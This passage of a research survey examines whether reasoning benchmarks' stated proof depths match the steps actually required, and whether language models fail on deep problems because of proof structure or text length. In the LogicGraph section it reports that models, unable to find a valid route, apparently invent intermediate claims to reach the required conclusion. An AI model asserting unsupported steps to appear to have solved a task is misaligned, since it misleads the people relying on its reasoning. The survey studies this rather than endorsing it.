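The comparison with FLD×2 isn't quite fair. In the ProofWriter audit, a step applies one of the problem's rules to known facts, and hypothetical syllogism, which combines two implications into one, isn't allowed. The smallest proofs average 5.05 steps at depth 5, so nearly all of them are single chains like the one from a to f. Allowing hypothetical syllogism would have made many of those mandatory steps avoidable. It makes sense to allow it for FLD×2 because that dataset's generator uses it. Each row of the table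 is a reasonable test of one dataset's own claims, but the difference between 4.74 and 2.08 comes partly from the inference rules each audit allows.

For FLD×2, part of the gap between 5 and 3.08 arises because the dataset counts a step for applying a general statement, such as "everything shadowed is unplanned", to a particular object, and the audit doesn't. Without those steps, the stated depth of 5 becomes 4.35 on average. The smallest proof matches this adjusted figure closely up to depth 4, but about half of the depth-5 problems have a real shortcut.

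The number of mandatory steps rises much more slowly than the labelled depth, from 0.84 at depth 1 to 2.08 at depth 5, while the average number of minimal proofs grows from about 1 to 3.56. None of the problems is over-determined, so a solver still needs all the premises of the smallest proof but can choose how to combine them.

Juran and colleagues repeated the FLD×2 audit with the dataset's own basic rules and three of its derived ones, and got almost the same result (an average of 0.95 mandatory steps across all depths, compared with 0.98). When they also allowed contraposition, the average at depth 5 fell from 2.08 to 1.37. The claim that most of the steps are optional is therefore fairly secure, but it covers only the problems that the audit's rules can solve, which excludes 35% of those at depth 5.

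The result is most extreme for ZebraLogic, where 71% of the cells that the audit's rules could fill in have no mandatory step, even though every clue is necessary for the complete solution. Some of these answers are given outright or take a single step. Of all cells, 33% are re-routed and 6% are over-determined.

A sample puzzle from Lin and colleagues shows how easily re-routing happens. The clues put Eric in the last of three houses and rule Arnold out of the first, so Peter must live in the first. A model can reach this conclusion by noting that nobody else can live there, or by placing Arnold in the second house, which leaves only the first for Peter. Both arguments use the same clues. A model can therefore get a cell right while ignoring most of the interactions in the puzzle, so the score for complete puzzles is better evidence that it used the clues.

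In Blocksworld, most moves are forced, and 53% of the problems have only one shortest plan.

### Chains that cite too much

Some datasets use kinds of statement that the audit's rules don't cover. For these, Juran and colleagues asked the simpler question of which premises the answer depends on. A solver can, without a list of inference rules, find every minimal set of premises that still gives the answer.

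They applied this to ProverQA, a set of 1,500 problems introduced in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its generator starts from the conclusion and adds a relevant rule. An automated theorem prover computes which truth values the facts in that rule must have, and the generator then repeats the process for each of those facts. A language model turns the finished tree into a short story about a named character. Qi and colleagues call a problem easy if its reasoning chain has one or two steps, medium if it has three to five, and hard if it has six to nine.

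The premises in a problem's reasoning chain are always enough to reach the answer, as the method guarantees. But a smaller set of premises is also enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones, so the label is least reliable for the problems labelled hardest. This result doesn't depend on the choice of rules, which makes it the audit's most robust evidence that stated lengths can mislead.

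Not every dataset has this issue. Problems in FOLIO, which people wrote by hand, need on average 4.1 of their 6.6 premises, and 93% of the problems in a corrected version have only one minimal set of premises. In LogicGraph, a benchmark designed to allow many proofs, none of the large problems has a premise that every proof needs.

Problems outside logic can also need fewer steps than their labels state. One dataset describes objects in seven boxes, then lists operations that add, remove or move them, and asks what a box contains at the end. Its measure of difficulty is the number of operations that changed that box, but later operations can overwrite earlier ones. When five or more operations had changed the box, the answer depended on fewer of them in 94% of cases. The basic version can be solved by finding the last sentence that mentions each object.

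### Making every planted step mandatory

One way to fix the labels is to generate problems as usual and keep only those in which every planted step is mandatory. This works for short proofs but discards most long ones. In propositional logic, where letters stand for whole statements, 52% of ordinary eight-step problems passed the test, compared with 5% of 30-step problems. Most steps in a typical planted problem are mandatory (87% of the smallest proof in another sample), but a long proof has many places where a shortcut can appear, and a single shortcut disqualifies the problem.

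Juran and colleagues therefore avoid the shortcuts during construction:

1. The user requests certain rules or a certain shape of proof, and perhaps some distractors.
2. The program starts from the conclusion and works backwards, choosing a rule for each statement that still needs a proof. Before it places a rule, it checks a list of patterns that are known to have shortcuts. If the rule would complete one of them, it chooses another.
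3. It fills in fresh names, so that unrelated statements don't match by accident, and adds the distractors.
4. It runs the removal test on the finished problem and accepts the problem only if every planned step is mandatory.
5. If some proof avoids a planned step, the program works out which pattern was responsible, confirms that the pattern has a shortcut in general, adds it to the list and tries again.

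The list for propositional logic has six patterns. In one, a modus ponens step feeds another, such as going from x to y and then from y to z. Hypothetical syllogism gives x→z, which leads from x to z directly. This works whatever x, y and z stand for, so the program can reject the pattern without looking at the rest of the problem. Juran and colleagues prove that such shortcuts carry over to larger problems if different names stay different and no step occurs twice in the planned proof.

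As a result, the generator never builds a chain like the one from a to f while hypothetical syllogism is available. It has to find other ways to make a problem deep. One of its problems has the premises n∨k, j, t→g, ¬g and j→(¬t→(¬n∧b)), and the task is to derive k:

1. From t→g and ¬g, infer ¬t (a rule called modus tollens).
2. From j and j→(¬t→(¬n∧b)), infer ¬t→(¬n∧b).
3. From ¬t and ¬t→(¬n∧b), infer ¬n∧b.
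4. From ¬n∧b, infer ¬n.
5. From n∨k and ¬n, infer k (disjunctive syllogism).

This is the only minimal proof under the audit's rules, and it has size 5 and depth 4. The method also met 99 to 100% of requests for long proofs (20 to 60 steps), taking at most about a third of a second per problem.

All of this depends on the generator being correct, so each problem comes with a certificate that can be checked by a separate program that shares no code with the generator. The certificate contains the proof, the list of steps and premises said to be mandatory, and the logical question that determines the answer. The checker verifies each step of the proof and then repeats the removal tests, and the steps that fail them must be exactly the ones on the list. If the correct answer is that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true, the certificate instead describes countermodels, which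 are small imaginary situations that fit the premises, with the conclusion true in some and false in others.

Juran and colleagues ran the checker on 540 certificates from nine logics, and all passed. They also tampered with certificates, for example by adding false claims that a step was mandatory (53 cases) or leaving out a mandatory step (531 cases). The checker detected every change that made a certificate wrong. It does not verify the inference rules, but the team separately used a solver to prove that each rule is sound. No program checks the English wording, which matters for convoluted premises such as j→(¬t→(¬n∧b)).

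### Are these the right rules for a language model?

The rule systems in the audit have no subproofs, so they cannot use conditional proof, proof by cases or proof by contradiction. The audit therefore leaves out 16% of all FLD×2 problems and some ZebraLogic cells. Adding subproofs could only make more steps avoidable. FLD×2's steps would still be mostly optional, but the mandatory steps in ProofWriter or in the constructed problems might become avoidable.

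Even a small change to the rules can have this effect. If we add contraposition, the constructed proof above no longer needs its first step, because t→g becomes ¬g→¬t, and modus ponens then gives ¬t.

A generator that requires every step to be mandatory also excludes any problem that can be solved in more than one way. Even two general statements, "all A are B" and "all B are C", allow two routes if the rules can chain them. The constructed problems are therefore unusual, and a model's accuracy on them may not predict its accuracy on ordinary problems.

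A deeper difficulty is that a language model doesn't come with a list of rules, and some evidence suggests that modus ponens is the wrong unit for counting its steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to find the next step on a path between two points in a graph, which is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof from premises like "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur." The researchers then altered the networks' internal operations one at a time to see which affected the answer.

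For each point, the networks stored a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets instead of following the path one step at a time. If one layer had established that point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next could record that 5 is reachable from 1. In logic, this is hypothetical syllogism, applied to many statements at once. The paths can double in length with each layer, so a chain of five implications needs only three rounds, the same as the depth of the shallowest proof from a to f. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same doubling in a mathematical proof, where a layer that receives all paths of up to r links can join them in pairs to cover paths of up to 2r.

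For a network like this, no step in the chain from a to f is mandatory. But the networks that Saparov and colleagues studied were tiny, only performed search, and in this experiment answered without writing any reasoning. They also often combined smaller sets than they could have. A large model that writes out its reasoning may apply modus ponens one sentence at a time, though InstructGPT sometimes skipped steps in the PrOntoQA tests. The right unit may therefore differ between models, and even between two answers from the same model.

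This limits what we can infer from the number of mandatory steps. If a model can use all the audit's rules and some others, the number is an upper limit on how many steps it can't avoid. If it can't use some of the audit's rules reliably, it may have to take steps that are optional on paper. The number is safer to use for ranking problems. In the test that fused pairs of steps into single rules, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.98 for minimum depth). Juran and colleagues also tested directly whether mandatory steps predict language models' errors.

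The premises a problem requires are a more reliable measure than the number of steps, because they don't depend on the rules. The conclusion f doesn't follow from any five of the chain's six premises, so a model that answers by sound reasoning has to use all six, whatever steps it takes.

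## Do models fail because the proof is deep or because the text is long?

A language model may get a deep problem wrong because the proof has many levels or because the model loses track of a long text. ProLoNg, published by Al-Negheimish and colleagues in October 2026, is the most direct attempt to separate these causes. It contains 2,400 questions about Prolog programs, with proofs up to 22 levels deep, compared with a maximum of five in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA.

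### Programs up to 22 levels deep

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. One of the researchers' examples is a company's access policy, which has four rules:

1. An employee may access a system if the system is approved for the employee and the employee has completed security training.
2. A system is approved for an employee if the system is authorized and the employee is verified.
3. An employee is verified if they have passed a background check.
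4. An employee passes the background check if they have a confirmed identity.

The facts are that the HR portal is authorized, Alice has completed her training, and her identity is confirmed. The question is whether Alice may access the HR portal. The proof uses each rule once, so its size is 4. Its depth is also 4, because each rule depends on the result of the one listed after it.

The test problems use meaningless names such as p(o1,o2), so knowledge of the world can't help. The generator starts from the goal, writes a rule for it, then writes a rule for each condition in that rule, and continues until it reaches facts. At least one branch has the full depth, and the others can stop earlier. Only one rule can prove any given goal, so a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack.

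Each program comes with two questions, one provable and one not. To make the unprovable one, the generator copies the facts for a different set of objects and alters one of the copies, which breaks the proof. The access policy might also list facts about Bob and the payroll system, for instance, but confirm somebody else's identity instead of Bob's. A question about Alice needs every rule but not the facts about Bob, so about half of the facts are distractors, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe every rule and fact as necessary.

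Most rules have more than one condition, so the programs grow quickly. The table gives medians.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 197 |
| 6 | 23 | 66 | 690 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 14 | 320 | 869 | 8,319 |
| 18 | 1,053 | 2,814 | 26,037 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

A proof applies each rule once, so the second column also gives the size of the proof. A typical proof of depth 22 has about 2,400 steps, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues call their proofs simple and linear.

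### Where accuracy falls

The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. Three were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The other five have downloadable weights: Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (4B and 27B). Each model answered 200 questions at each depth, and guessing would get half right.

All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near 50% at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier version by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim for the conference ICML, says in its abstract that all the models fail to beat chance as depth grows.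 But 67% is clearly better than chance, because someone guessing on 200 questions would nearly always score between 43% and 57%.

Several models scored near 50% because they gave the same answer almost every time, rather than guessing. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", which is right for half the questions. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer to 97 of the 100 provable questions and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. GPT-5.5 also drifted toward "unprovable", but less strongly. The two Qwen3.5 models mostly failed by running out of tokens before they answered.

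Al-Negheimish and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning at depth 22, using the full text for DeepSeek and OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 wrongly answered "unprovable", it began the proof correctly and then stated that a necessary fact was missing, although the program contained it. DeepSeek made the same kind of false statement on all 97 of the provable questions it called unprovable.

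The models found the flaw far less often than their accuracy on unprovable questions suggests. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but it named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 it named something that could be proved, and in the other 29 its reasoning was vague or absent. DeepSeek named the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct answers. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.5 sorted the explanations and people checked a tenth of its sorting.

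### One text, six depths

These results can't show whether depth or length caused the failures, because the two have a correlation of 0.97. With every two extra levels, the median program becomes about 1.8 times as long, so the logarithm of its length, which the regression used, rises almost linearly with depth. The regression on all eight models gave coefficients of −1.38 for length and −0.18 for depth, but this split is as unreliable as the earlier one for four models.

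So the researchers wrote 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked questions of six different depths about each. In the access policy, one could ask whether Alice may use the HR portal (depth 4), is verified (depth 2) or has a confirmed identity (depth 0), all from the same text. Four models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models) answered the 600 questions. The table compares their average accuracy with their results on the original problems.

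| Depth | Original: accuracy | Original: tokens | Shared text: accuracy | Shared text: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

The first row shows the effect of length. Answering a depth-0 question only requires checking whether a fact is in the program, yet accuracy dropped by about 14 points when the program grew from 133 tokens to 2,604. In the shared-text column, where the text stays the same, accuracy fell another 17 points as the questions got deeper. Together, the two drops roughly account for the whole fall from 99.1% to 69.8% in the original results.

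The coefficients mentioned earlier, −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, come from these answers. Both predictors are measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation of depth is about 3.4 levels here, so 3.4 extra levels multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.36, or about 0.70.

I would put less weight on the −0.54.

All 50 programs have the same maximum depth, so they differ in length mainly because some have more rules. Longer programs therefore also have larger proofs, and the coefficient may partly reflect proof size. The regression also does not account for the questions coming in groups of twelve about the same program. The first row of the table is better evidence that length matters, although it is an average over four models, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, was much weaker than the others.

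### Deeper proofs are also larger

The experiment held the text fixed but not the size of the proof. If the proofs inside the shared programs resemble the original ones, a question of depth 2 takes about 3 steps and a question of depth 10 about 95. The −0.36 therefore reflects both depth and size, and the data can't separate them.

The number of facts a proof needs could alone produce much of the pattern. Suppose a model overlooks one fact in a thousand, whatever the depth. A typical depth-10 proof needs about 134 facts, and the model would find them all 87% of the time. A typical depth-22 proof needs about 3,190, and the rate would fall to 4%. Overlooking one fact is enough to make a provable goal look unprovable, so the drift towards "unprovable" could come from ordinary oversights rather than a growing preference for that answer.

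A better test would keep the number of steps constant and vary only the depth of the proof. For example, 31 rules with two conditions each can form a balanced tree of depth 5, in which both conditions of each rule are proved by further rules until the bottom level, where the conditions are 32 facts. Another 31 such rules can form a chain of depth 31, in which each rule has one condition that is a fact and one that is proved by the next rule. The last rule's conditions are both facts, so the chain also uses 32. The two programs have the same size and practically the same length. If models did worse on the chain, depth itself would be the likely cause.

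Shallow questions, however, come with extra distractors. If these make a question harder, the shared-text experiment underestimates the combined effect of depth and size.

### Did the models run out of room?

Al-Negheimish and colleagues limited most models to 64,000 output tokens and the Qwen models to 82,000. They note that a higher limit might improve accuracy, especially on deep problems.

A proof at depth 10 has to establish about 229 statements, counting both facts and conclusions, so the token limit left 280 tokens for each, which was plenty. A proof at depth 22 has to establish about 5,600 statements, which left 11 tokens for each, so a model could hardly have written out the whole proof with any commentary.

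The Qwen3.5 models did run out of tokens, even on some depth-10 problems. *Oolong* (2025) reports the same behaviour on texts where nearly every line matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning tokens and gave no answer to 64% of the synthetic questions with 256,000 tokens of input.

But GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22 that is under four tokens per statement, hardly enough to write down a fact like r(o1). These models answered without writing out most of the proof, and a higher limit alone probably wouldn't have changed that. Long inputs may lead models to reason this briefly. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before unrelated problems and reports that added context shortens models' reasoning.

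### Adding premises that help

Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, separated length from the number of steps in a different way. They took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set and changed the numbers so that models couldn't rely on memorized solutions. They then gave a model the first few steps of the correct solution and let it continue. The number of steps supplied set the amount of input, and the researchers could check the model's results one, two or more steps ("hops") later.

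Six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, were tested on 165 problems. The share of correct results fell by 15 to 30% from one hop to five, but hardly changed with the number of premises supplied. The share stayed at 100% on the original problems, which had familiar numbers, so memorization had hidden the decline.

This result seems to contradict the effect of length in ProLoNg, but it comes from inputs with at most seven premises. When Pandey and colleagues used synthetic problems with longer solutions, accuracy fell as either the number of supplied steps or the number of hops increased. Unlike the distractors in ProLoNg, the supplied steps also solve part of the problem for the model.

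Hops only approximate depth because they count positions in the written solution. Two independent calculations count as two hops even though they add only one level. Many of the errors were also arithmetic mistakes that later steps carried forward, which wouldn't occur in a purely logical problem.

### Finding the next link

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models perform when they have to search. Its dataset, DeepRD, contains 2,220 problems. In one version, the model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points and has to find a path from a start to a goal. In the other, each link becomes a sentence such as "If someone is a cat, they are a mammal", and the model only has to give the next step of the proof.

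The main measure of difficulty is lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can tell which first step is right. If two branches leave the start and only one reaches the goal after 50 steps, the solver may have to follow both for 50 rounds. In a single chain the lookahead is always 1, because there is only one way to go. DeepRD varies the lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches from 2 to 16.

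DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, solved 96% and 99% of the hard problems in an older test of this kind, where the average lookahead is below 2. On DeepRD's path problems, every model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it. For the reasoning models, this happened at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. On the proofs in English, accuracy fell much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would give.

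More branches and more lookahead both make the list longer, so these curves don't separate the length of the text from the difficulty of the search. Single chains require no choice between branches, yet accuracy on shuffled lists still fell as the chains grew towards 1,536 links. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links in the order of the path instead, every model was nearly perfect. Depth, size and amount of text were the same in both orders, so none of them alone can explain the failures. The models could write out a very long chain, but they had trouble finding each next link in a shuffled list.

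Their written reasoning points to the same problem. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it overlooked a link in the middle of the path 15 times, often saying that the link was "not listed". In another 5 it missed one of the branches at the start. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake on ProLoNg a year later. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less on the largest problems than on medium ones.

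### When the model has to write the proof

In ProLoNg, a model that loses track can answer "unprovable". *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that option by telling models what to prove and asking for as many different proofs as possible. Its 900 problems have an average depth of 6 and between 2 and 19 proofs each. A language model translates each step the tested model writes into logic, and an automated theorem prover checks it.

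On deeper problems, models found a valid proof less often, and a larger share of their attempts were invalid. Reasoning models declined less than general ones. The table shows how often four of the models found at least one valid proof, by the number of proofs available.

| Model | 2–4 proofs | 5–7 proofs | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 85.0% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
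| o3 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |

Problems with more proofs tend to have more text. One problem with 4 proofs has 20 premises, and another with 7 has 53. Their proofs are hardly any longer, though (the correlation between number of proofs and proof length is 0.06). Models still did slightly better on these problems, presumably because there were more ways to succeed. Extra text therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, and its effect depends on what it contains.

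The errors in LogicGraph also differ from those in ProLoNg. Models seldom misread the premises. Far more often, they drew a conclusion that didn't follow or left out a premise that the step needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that when models can't find a valid route, they invent intermediate claims to reach the required conclusion. The form of the question probably explains part of this difference. In ProLoNg, a model that overlooks a premise can call the goal unprovable, but in LogicGraph it still has to reach the conclusion.

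### Newer models and natural texts

No one appears to have published ProLoNg results for models released after April 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the older Qwen3.5-4B. Its 6,550 questions are about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, such as financial reports and scientific articles.

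Their regression includes depth, text length, the share of the text that contains relevant evidence, and how widely that evidence is scattered. For each measure, they estimated how the score changes between a question at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th, holding the other measures constant. The score fell by 1.60 points for depth, 1.66 for length, 2.14 for the share of evidence and 1.10 for scatter.

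The share of evidence is a rough counterpart to proof size, because it reflects how much material the answer requires. Depth still had an effect after the regression accounted for this share, which the ProLoNg data couldn't show. As in ProLoNg, depth and length had effects of similar size. The effects are small, partly because these questions are shallow, with about a third needing only one step. Depth made a difference of only 0.66 points for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 2.78 for Qwen3.5-4B.

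The depth labels are also much less reliable than those of a generated proof. Gemini 3.7 Flash drew the reasoning graph for each question, and a second model assigned the same depth in only 66% of cases. Random errors in these labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But these are existing questions rather than controlled variations of one problem, so deeper questions may also be harder in ways the regression doesn't measure.

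*AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the best explanation for some evidence, shows a similar decline in accuracy among inputs of similar length. On inputs under 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. But the benchmark doesn't set the number of steps, and the model may write more of them when a problem is hard.

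Generated problems avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the number of steps. On problems that had fewer than 15 premises and required every planted step, Juran and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 58% for proofs of up to 7 steps to 17% for proofs of 13 or more.

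## Do required steps predict errors better than stated length?

A dataset's label gives the length of one proof, and a solver can often avoid some of that proof's steps. If avoidable steps don't make a language model more likely to err, the number of mandatory steps should predict its errors better than the label does. Juran and colleagues tested models on FLD×2, where the label and the number of mandatory steps differ most, and on problems they constructed themselves, where the two numbers are equal.

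### What goes wrong on FLD×2

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b each attempted 763 FLD×2 problems at low reasoning effort. In each problem the premises either prove or refute the conclusion, but the models could also answer "neutral", meaning the premises do neither. DeepSeek got 90.5% right and gpt-oss 67.0%. DeepSeek's figure excludes 59 replies without an answer, and counting those as errors lowers it to 83.5%. Almost every wrong answer was "neutral", so the models failed to find a proof rather than finding a wrong one.

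Errors became more common as the stated length grew. But longer FLD×2 proofs also more often use universal facts, which are general statements such as "everything shadowed is unplanned". When the proof used one, gpt-oss's accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 77.4% when it didn't. DeepSeek's was 77.3%, compared with 95.7%. Even among problems with the same stated length, gpt-oss's accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points lower when the proof used a universal fact.

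Juran and colleagues fitted one logistic regression for each model, with the possible causes as predictors. The table gives the change in the log odds of a correct answer per standard deviation of each predictor, with 95% intervals.

| Predictor | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Stated length | −0.06 (−0.92 to 0.84) | −0.69 (−1.43 to 0.25) |
| Size of the smallest proof | −0.19 (−0.96 to 0.55) | 0.06 (−0.70 to 0.64) |
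| Smallest proof is shorter than stated | −0.30 (−0.68 to 0.09) | −0.37 (−0.79 to −0.04) |
| Proof uses a universal fact | −0.79 (−1.16 to −0.48) | −0.47 (−0.77 to −0.19) |

The last row is the clearest. About 30% of the problems use a universal fact, so going from no universal facts to one is a change of a little over two standard deviations. That change cuts gpt-oss's odds of a correct answer to a little over a third of their previous value, and DeepSeek's to about a sixth.

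The intervals in the gpt-oss column are far too wide to conclude that stated length (−0.69) predicts errors better than the size of the smallest proof (0.06). In the audit, the size of the smallest proof closely tracked stated length up to depth 4, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The same was true of depth and length in the original ProLoNg programs.

For this reason, Juran and colleagues tested the three depth measures as a block. They fitted the regression with universal facts alone, then added all three measures and compared how probable each version made the models' actual results. Even useless predictors improve the fit a little by luck, and the p-value estimates how often luck alone would improve it at least this much. It was 0.02 for DeepSeek and below 0.001 for gpt-oss. Adding universal facts to the three depth measures gave a p-value below 0.001 for both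 models. So the depth measures as a group help predict errors, and so do universal facts. But because the test doesn't separate the depth measures from one another, it doesn't show whether stated length or the smallest proof is the better predictor.

None of the three measures counts mandatory steps. The closest test is a separate regression that includes the forced share, the fraction of the smallest proof that is mandatory. With stated length, smallest proof and universal facts held fixed, a higher forced share was associated with *fewer* errors for gpt-oss (0.47, interval 0.28 to 0.68). Juran and colleagues detected no effect for DeepSeek.

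For a given proof size, gpt-oss did better on problems with a higher forced share, even though they have more steps that the model can't avoid. This is the opposite of what one would expect if only mandatory steps added difficulty. Problems with a lower forced share may be harder because premises that combine in several orders are confusing, or because those problems contain harder statements. The regression can't distinguish these explanations. The pattern may also not be general, since models did slightly better on LogicGraph when more proofs were available. On FLD×2, at least, replacing the label with the number of mandatory steps would not give a good measure of difficulty.

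### Changing "something" to "everything"

The models' replies suggested that universal facts caused trouble partly because of their wording. In FLD×2, these facts usually contain "some", "somebody" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". This sentence is intended as a general rule, but the models took it to be about a particular man, as many human readers would. One reply objected that the text "does not state that every shadowed thing is unplanned".

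Juran and colleagues took 161 problems whose reference proof uses such a fact and changed only the quantifier word, for example from "something" to "everything". They gave each version to each model three times. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss (interval for the gain, 0 to 13 points) and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek (−1 to 11). Both gains are borderline. They are based only on replies obtained on the same day, because accuracy on the unchanged problems differed by about as much between this run and an earlier one. A difference of about five points between accuracies from different days may therefore not reflect a real change.

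Even if the gains are real, they are much smaller than the 20 to 40 points gpt-oss lost with a universal fact, so most of the difficulty probably comes from something else. It may come from the step of applying the general statement to a particular object. The audit doesn't count that step, so the "universal fact" predictor may partly measure proof structure.

Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same planning task as Blocksworld with different names for things, is a much stronger example of the effect of wording. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have the same plan lengths, mandatory moves and numbers of plans. Yet models older than OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored as high as 62.6% on Blocksworld and under 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. No measure of structure could have predicted that drop, because the structure didn't change.

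### When every step is mandatory

The constructed problems avoid both complications. Every planted step is mandatory, so no shorter proof exists, and general statements always use "every", "all" or "no". Juran and colleagues generated 600 problems about which individuals have which properties, with 1 to 20 mandatory steps. The table gives accuracy on the 407 problems whose premises prove or refute the conclusion.

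| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (low effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b (low effort) | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |

For gpt-oss, the collapse began at four steps, and more reasoning effort barely helped. When it failed, it again answered "neutral". In every error Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on ProLoNg. Accuracy on the neutral problems was 97 to 99%, but a model can get these right by failing to find a proof, as with "unprovable" on ProLoNg.

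DeepSeek made no errors, so it could handle 13 or more mandatory steps in clear English. With the same low effort, it had missed almost a tenth of the FLD×2 problems, whose proofs have at most about eight steps. Those errors must have come mainly from something other than the number of steps. How well the number of steps predicts errors depends heavily on the model.

Problems with more mandatory steps also tend to have more premises. A regression for gpt-oss at high effort gives the two nearly equal weight, −0.63 for mandatory steps (−1.00 to −0.33) and −0.66 for premises (−1.07 to −0.25). An increase of one standard deviation in either roughly halves the odds of a correct answer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues similarly found that length and depth both mattered when they asked questions of different depth about the same text. Gemma's coefficients are −2.29 for mandatory steps (−5.67 to −1.32)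 and 0.48 for premises (−0.29 to 1.34), but it made only about ten errors, too few to separate the two effects reliably.

The fall from 58% to 17% among problems with fewer than 15 premises also suggests that the number of premises doesn't fully explain the errors. However, this check only partly controls for that number. If every step combines two statements, a 13-step proof needs 14 premises, while a 3-step proof needs only 4. Unless distractors make up the difference, the long proofs in this group still have more premises than the short ones.

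Juran and colleagues call the number of mandatory steps "certified depth", but it counts rule applications, so the table shows an effect of proof size rather than depth. More importantly, the stated length, the size of the smallest proof and the number of mandatory steps are all equal in these problems. The results therefore show that the length of the necessary proof predicts gpt-oss's errors, even after accounting for the number of premises, but not that mandatory steps predict them better than stated length does.

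### Studies that measure length

Most studies of this question measure either length or structure. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) measures length, comparing how often models fail on mathematics problems with the word counts of each problem and its reference solution. Every model failed more often as both counts increased. The paper leaves open whether length itself matters or merely reflects how complicated the mathematics is.

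In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) studied length in a setting where a program checks every proof. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to translate files between four programs for writing and checking formal proofs (Lean 4, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light). A translation counted as correct only if the target program accepted the whole file. GPT-5.5 did best, but it correctly translated only 10.5% of the proof files, compared with 29.1% of a larger set of files that contained theorem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

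In the raw data, each doubling of a proof file's length roughly halves the translation success rate. Part of this drop comes from where the long files originate. One group of files is self-contained, and these typically have about 5,000 characters. The other group comes from real mathematical libraries. These files typically have about 17,000 characters, and translating them also requires knowing the target library's names and conventions. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the self-contained proofs and 5.2% of the library proofs.

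Length still has a clear effect (−0.42 over all tasks) when the regression includes the group, the model and the two proof assistants. The coefficient is −0.54 for proofs but only −0.10 for statements. Length therefore seems to matter mostly for proofs, since long statement files should have caused similar trouble if long text were the main problem. However, the proof files are also much longer, and the model has to write a whole proof as well as read one. *ITPEVAL* doesn't measure the depth or size of the proofs, so it can't separate these explanations.

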